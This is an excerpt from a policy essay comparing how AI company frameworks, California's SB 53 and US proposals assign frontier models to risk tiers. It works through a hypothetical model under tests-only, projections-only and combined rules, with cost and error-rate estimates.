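| Anthropic | Provide evidence for a broader argument about risk | Cross the threshold for AI research by itself | Whether the argument is strong enough, with few fixed numbers |
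| OpenAI | Place a model in High or Critical, together with expert assessments | Start work on safeguards, as with biology in June 2025 | Whether the evidence rules a danger out |
| Google DeepMind | Set off an alert below the critical level | Speed up work on safeguards if the critical level looks near | Whether a model past the alert has reached the critical level |

Anthropic's rule for AI research takes effect earliest but is the hardest for outsiders to check. The forecasts behind its November 2026 decision, for example, were redacted. Google DeepMind's alert is easier to check because it depends on a test of an existing model, but it gives no warning about a model that jumps past both levels at once. OpenAI's precautionary decisions fall in between, since they start from tests of an existing model but don't require proof.

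A company could combine the strongest parts of all three approaches. It would start security work based on a forecast and the remaining work when a model triggered an alert. It would then move the model to a higher risk tier unless it could rule out the danger. Every step would still depend on the company's own evidence.

### California's law and the US proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies more on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure, and applies from the start of a training run if the developer intends to exceed that threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they assess models against them. They must also publish a report with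 each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or require companies to forecast when they will cross them. The only projection in the law is planned compute. SB 53 is still compatible with the EU code, and METR (2025) drew on both for an updated version of its example framework. In that framework, the developer compares a model's assessed risk with the tiers and checks whether the safeguards are strong enough for that level.

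California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation. A single fine of that size wouldn't deter the developer in the earlier example, which could save $50 million by misreporting a result, even if detection were certain. The law probably depends more on publicity, and on the whistleblowers it protects, than on fines.

Several US proposals would go further. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a federal hazard scale, so companies would no longer define their own tiers, as they do under the California and EU rules. Amodei proposes an assessment before training, which would add the forecast that SB 53 lacks. The forecast would be most useful if companies had to record it, so that someone could compare it with the finished model.

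Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body whose scope would depend on benchmarks. This would avoid the errors of a compute threshold, such as missing a small but highly capable model that used little compute. But the body couldn't know before a model was trained whether it would be covered, so it would need either a forecast of the model's score or a compute threshold as a backup. It would also have to replace its benchmarks regularly and, like the EU, choose between a fixed and a moving reference.

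### One model under three rules

A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how the methods compare. Its developer trains it from January to the end of April and is ready to release it on 1 July. The higher cyber tier starts at a time horizon of 40 hours. The developer's previous model had a horizon of 20 hours in January. If horizons double every four months, Heron should reach 40 hours by the end of training. In June, the developer tests it with an ordinary harness and gets 30 hours. With the best available tools, Heron's real horizon is 45 hours, so it belongs in the higher tier.

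If the rule uses only tests, Heron has no tier until June, so its weights have only basic protection during training. The June result puts it in the lower tier, and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. Outside researchers discover its real ability at the start of October, after the public has had access for three months.

Under a rule that uses only projections, the forecast correctly puts Heron in the higher tier from January. But the developer could have assumed a doubling time of seven months, which would have given a forecast of only 30 hours and put Heron in the lower tier. Test results also can't change a model's tier once the forecast has set it. A second model, Wren, has the same forecast as Heron but a real horizon of 25 hours, so it keeps expensive safeguards it doesn't need.

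**A model stays in the higher tier until outside tests justify a lower one.** Heron starts in the higher tier because of the forecast, and the developer's own result of 30 hours can't move it down. Outside evaluators test both models for two months from 1 July, then confirm Heron's tier and clear Wren. This rule is an illustration and doesn't appear in any of the laws or company frameworks described above. It limits how much a company can gain from its own figures, as the output floor does for banks. The closest existing rule is the EU's presumption about compute, which a developer can rebut with its own arguments.

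To compare the costs over the first year, suppose the higher tier costs the developer $5 million a month before 1 July and $20 million a month afterward, mostly in lost sales. Suppose also that a dangerous model without the tier's safeguards would cause expected harm of $10 million a month before release and $60 million a month after release, and that the safeguards would prevent all of this harm.

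| Rule | Heron (dangerous) | Wren (a false alarm) | Average, if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | $300 million | $0 | $150 million |
| Projections only | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Higher tier until outside tests justify a lower one | $150 million | $70 million | $110 million |

Under a rule that uses only tests, Heron causes $240 million in expected harm before the researchers discover its ability. The developer then pays $60 million for three months of safeguards. The combined rule costs the developer $150 million. So the developer would prefer the tests-only rule even if it knew Heron was dangerous, because other people would bear most of the harm.

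The $70 million for Wren is the price of a false alarm, and it depends mainly on how long outside testing takes:

| Wait for outside results after 1 July | Cost of a false alarm | The combined rule is cheaper than tests only if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | 17% |
| 1 month | $50 million | 25% |
| 2 months | $70 million | 32% |
| 6 months | $150 million | 50% |

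If outside evaluators are so busy that they need six months, then in the first year the combined rule is no better than projections alone. Evaluators who already work inside the company could start before release and shorten the wait. A regulator could also apply the rule only to models with a substantial chance of danger. At a 10% chance of danger, the rule would cost $78 million on average, compared with $30 million for tests only. But if the possible harm were ten times as large, the rule would be worth using whenever the chance of danger was above about 3%.

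Outside evaluators can also be wrong. Suppose they miss one dangerous model in five, and a model they wrongly clear does harm for the remaining four months of the year. The average cost of the combined rule rises from $110 million to $126 million, which is still less than $150 million. But their mistakes may last longer than the developer's, because people have less reason to keep checking a model that outsiders have approved.

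Using the higher of two estimates generally makes false alarms more common and misses rarer. Suppose a test and a forecast have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, and a model's real ability is one standard deviation below the threshold. Either estimate alone would wrongly put the model in the higher tier 16% of the time, while the higher of the two would do so 29% of the time. For a model one standard deviation above the threshold, using the higher estimate reduces the chance of a miss from 16% to 2.5%.

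Those figures assume that the test and the forecast have unrelated errors. If the developer extrapolates its forecast from earlier tests with the same weak harness, both will tend to be too low, and the rule will miss dangerous models much more often. Heron's developer could put the model in the lower tier from the start just by choosing the seven-month doubling time, because the forecast and the test would then both show 30 hours. The rule therefore needs a forecast from someone other than the developer, or at least a doubling time set by the regulator.
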